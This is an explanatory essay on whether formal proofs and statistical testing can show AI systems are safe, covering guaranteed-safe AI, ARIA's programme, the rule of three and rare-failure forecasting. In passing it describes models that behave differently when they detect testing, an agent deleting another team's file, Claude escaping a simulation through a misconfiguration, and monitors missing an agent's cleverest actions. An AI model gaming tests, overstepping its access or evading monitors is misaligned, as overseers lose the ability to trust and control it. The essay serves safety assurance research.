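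The designer, human or AI, can write a program and its proof together, so nobody would have to analyse arbitrary programs. But Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs deployed this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would turn its method into ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add, then wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

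The proof covers the Python program, so it helps only if people run that program instead of the network. That is easy when the task is addition, but replacing a language model would require ordinary code that can do what the model does.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs concern symbols, while most serious AI risks concern people and physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that its software was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

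Dickson finds the other proposed uses even less realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA-making machines with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating years of activity in a human body's roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from, and Google's researchers needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of one brain.

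*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be vague as long as it is right. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't give the exact value, but it may be enough for a safety proof. For a virus, one could check, without simulating the body, whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

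Those rejected therapies are false alarms, which over-approximation usually produces. Whether they are acceptable depends on the field. A laboratory might tolerate a machine that rejects some harmless orders, but few people would use a chatbot that withheld every answer it could not prove harmless.

A more serious problem is that an over-approximation has to include everything that can happen. If a virus could enter cells by a route biologists don't know about, the proof would be valid but still reach a false conclusion. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that our knowledge of biology is nowhere near complete enough for this, since nobody knows what roughly 40% of human RNA does. Dickson also notes that DNA can do harm without belonging to a virus, for example if someone inserts it into a person's cells with a gene-editing tool.

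*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a second safeguard for when the model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, not that the main controller is safe indefinitely. This suits a power grid, where operators can measure the voltage many times a second and fall back on cautious settings. It would not help much with a released virus, because there would be no backup to switch to by the time anyone noticed the difference.

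The two sides disagree less about language models. The same reply concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends guarantees for well-understood systems such as supply chains and electrical grids.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

AI became much better at writing proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted in 2023. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems. Claude's bug proofs in Mizzle show how little effort some machine-checked proofs now take.

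But Dickson had also argued that modelling and specification are harder than proving, and this matters more as proofs get easier to produce. Suppose an AI has to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof is easy. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reasonably argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover all cases, but a checker still can't detect a missing requirement.

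ARIA, a British government research funder, runs Safeguarded AI, the main programme to put guarantees into practice. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised models for this work because general models were improving so fast. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million set aside for training into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, starting with cybersecurity.

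David Dalrymple, who led the programme until 2026, now describes its aim as containing an unsafe AI rather than proving an AI safe. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compares such an AI to uranium in an engineered vessel. People would take out only products, such as software or a small single-purpose network, that came with proofs. For the most dangerous systems, he would allow only questions with a single correct answer, so that the AI could not hide anything in its choice of answer. He guesses that such questions account for 5% to 12% of economic output. He still considers this approach technically possible, but no longer expects governments and companies to agree to it.

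The guarantees now under development mostly concern software and machinery that AI helps to build, while developers still depend on tests for the language models that people already use.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers try it n times on independent, randomly chosen examples of real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

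(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion of the problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and notes that it often comes up in clinical trials, where companies claim safety based on the absence of side effects.

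The rule of three is a good approximation even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating AI, found no false detections in 54 cases and calculated an exact upper limit of 5.40% on the false detection rate. The rule of three gives 5.56%.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 300 times a day.

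| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number could also be zero, and the tests cannot distinguish the two. Improving the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

A test without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than even careful writers sometimes assume. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the car's failure rate is below three per million miles.

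*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes this as a theorem. For any limit on the number of tests, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the tests are. For example, if a model does something harmful once in a million uses, all 10,000 tests in an evaluation will come back clean 99% of the time. A model that never does it would pass every time, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two.

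### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, random samples of real use, which safety tests seldom are. Suppose 1% of a million daily sessions are very long, the system fails in 10% of these, and the testers tried only short sessions. They could record 10,000 clean tests and calculate an upper limit of 300 failures a day, when the true number is 1,000.

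Repeating a test doesn't help much either, because ten thousand attempts at one task limit the estimated failure rate for that task but give no information about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how AI developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts in its Gemini report, depending on the task. None of these published numbers can simply be plugged into the rule of three. Some reports gave 0% without the number of tests or the rounding method, and a rate that rounds to 0% could be almost half a percent.

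Attackers don't choose inputs at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might never turn up in a billion ordinary conversations, but once someone publishes it, thousands of people can use it the same day. Ordinary use also changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them.

Extra tests may add very little if a model can detect that it is in a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. All the results then reflect that strategy, so combining many kinds of test cannot reveal more than the model's behavior under that strategy does.

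### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Ordinary tests record only whether each answer was bad, not how likely a bad answer was. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure the chance of a bad answer to each request, which they call the elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

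Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reach 10⁻³. Looking at ten times as many requests has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase reduces it by a quarter again:

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected |
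|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·²⁷, or about 5% |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test and did not study what happens when real requests differ from test requests.

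Later results were less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the same method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

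Other methods estimate small probabilities directly. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will usually produce no harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered, unsafe version of the model and corrects for the alteration. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those 250 answers. The estimate for the original is then ½ × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

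Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of still rarer events by dividing each event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a probability of 1/10 given the one before, which is high enough to measure. They tested this on very small language models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that searched for an actual input often found none and estimated zero. The staged method avoids this by working on the network's internal values, but it relies on an approximate description of which values occur. It can therefore count a combination of values that no text would produce, so its estimate doesn't provide a witness.

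### Does fixing a failure make the system safer?

When a programmer adds a missing null check, the fix covers every run that passes through that line, and an analyser can confirm the fix by examining the new code, as Pulse-X did for OpenSSL. But when a developer retrains a neural network on a failing input, there is no changed line of code to examine.

The two-pixel network from earlier wrongly labels the image (0.8, 0.2) "edge" because s, the sum of a = 0.6 and b = 0, is above 0.5. Suppose we train the network on this image until it gets the right answer, by reducing the weight on a from 1 to 0.8. Now s is 0.48, and the network labels the image "plain".

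This fixes every failing image in that corner of the allowed square, including ones that nobody had tested. But the mirror image, (0.2, 0.8), still gives s = 0.6 and fails. Training on the first image could not have changed this, because b was 0 there, so its weight did not affect the answer. The fix also made an unwanted change outside the allowed square, where the answer for the image (1, 0.45) went from "edge" to "plain".

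Evidence from language models is limited. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays of the July incident, but possibly only because they recognised the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* found that fine-tuning could make a model's worst failures much easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or performance on its main task. Training can therefore change even the rarest behaviour systematically, but the experiment was designed to make failures predictable and isn't evidence of how far a repair extends.

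Answering that would take a new search after each repair, with inputs not used in training. The old tests are no longer suitable because a model trained on them may pass them without improving on anything else. The count of clean results for the rule of three also has to restart from zero, since the earlier results came from a different model.

Counting the failures already found can help show how many kinds remain. According to a classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 3,000 sessions have produced 30 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance is about 1%. If almost every kind has appeared many times, few new ones are likely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops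 an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers look at the results. It tests the method on random samples from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, where the true chance is known. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only if future sessions resemble the sample, and someone has to decide when two failures count as the same kind.

### Proofs around the model, tests of the model

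A language model usually acts through ordinary software, which people can verify. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file from a shared cache sends its commands through a program that decides which files it may change. If engineers prove that this program rejects every deletion outside the agent's own folder, the agent cannot delete the other team's file. Engineers don't need to understand the agent's neural network to prove this, and the proof stays valid when the developer retrains the network.

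Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs for such software used to take enormous effort, which AI may now reduce. ARIA's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

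A similar barrier would have helped in the four incidents in which a configuration mistake let Claude reach real systems. If the evaluators had proved that their network configuration blocked all outside connections, and had run exactly that configuration, Claude could not have left the simulation.

Many harmful actions are permitted. An agent that may write to its own folder can put faulty code there, and an agent that may send messages can pressure a maintainer. No access rule separates these actions from useful work, so testers should concentrate their search on them. The proof also helps testers, who no longer need to spend time on attacks that the software rules out.

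For the failures that remain, developers can add a monitor and estimate how often both the agent and the monitor fail. Suppose tests show that the agent takes a harmful action in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and other tests show that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 harmful actions. Multiplying these limits gives at most 1 missed harmful action per 100,000 tasks, or 10 a day at a million tasks a day. If each limit has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

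The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches this agent's harmful actions as reliably as it caught the ones in its tests. Dalrymple and colleagues state a similar condition, that redundant safety components must fail independently. An agent's rarest and cleverest actions may be the ones a monitor misses, particularly if the monitor is a similar model. In the worst case it misses all of them, and the limit returns to 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 a day.

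### Which evidence suits which decision

A developer deciding whether to release a writing assistant can tolerate some failures, but an operator deciding whether to let an AI control a dam cannot. The table lists the decisions that each kind of evidence can reasonably support.

| Evidence | Decisions it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed failure | withdrawing a claim of safety, delaying a release, starting a repair | how often the failure happens |
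| n clean tests drawn from real use | accepting a failure rate of up to about 3/n | rarer failures, attacks and changes in use |
| A forecast from a smaller test | testing more, limiting the number of users, watching for a particular failure | whether the trend continues |
| A proof about ordinary software | letting an untrusted model work behind it | harm through permitted actions |
| A proof based on a model of the world | automating a well-understood process that has a monitor and a backup | anything the model omits |

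The statistical evidence is not enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. A system used a million times a day is used 365 million times a year. To keep the upper limit on expected failures below one a year, testers would need to run about 1.1 billion tests without a failure, all representative of that year's use. If nobody can run that many tests or prove the failure impossible, the operator can still remove the system's access to whatever would make the failure catastrophic.
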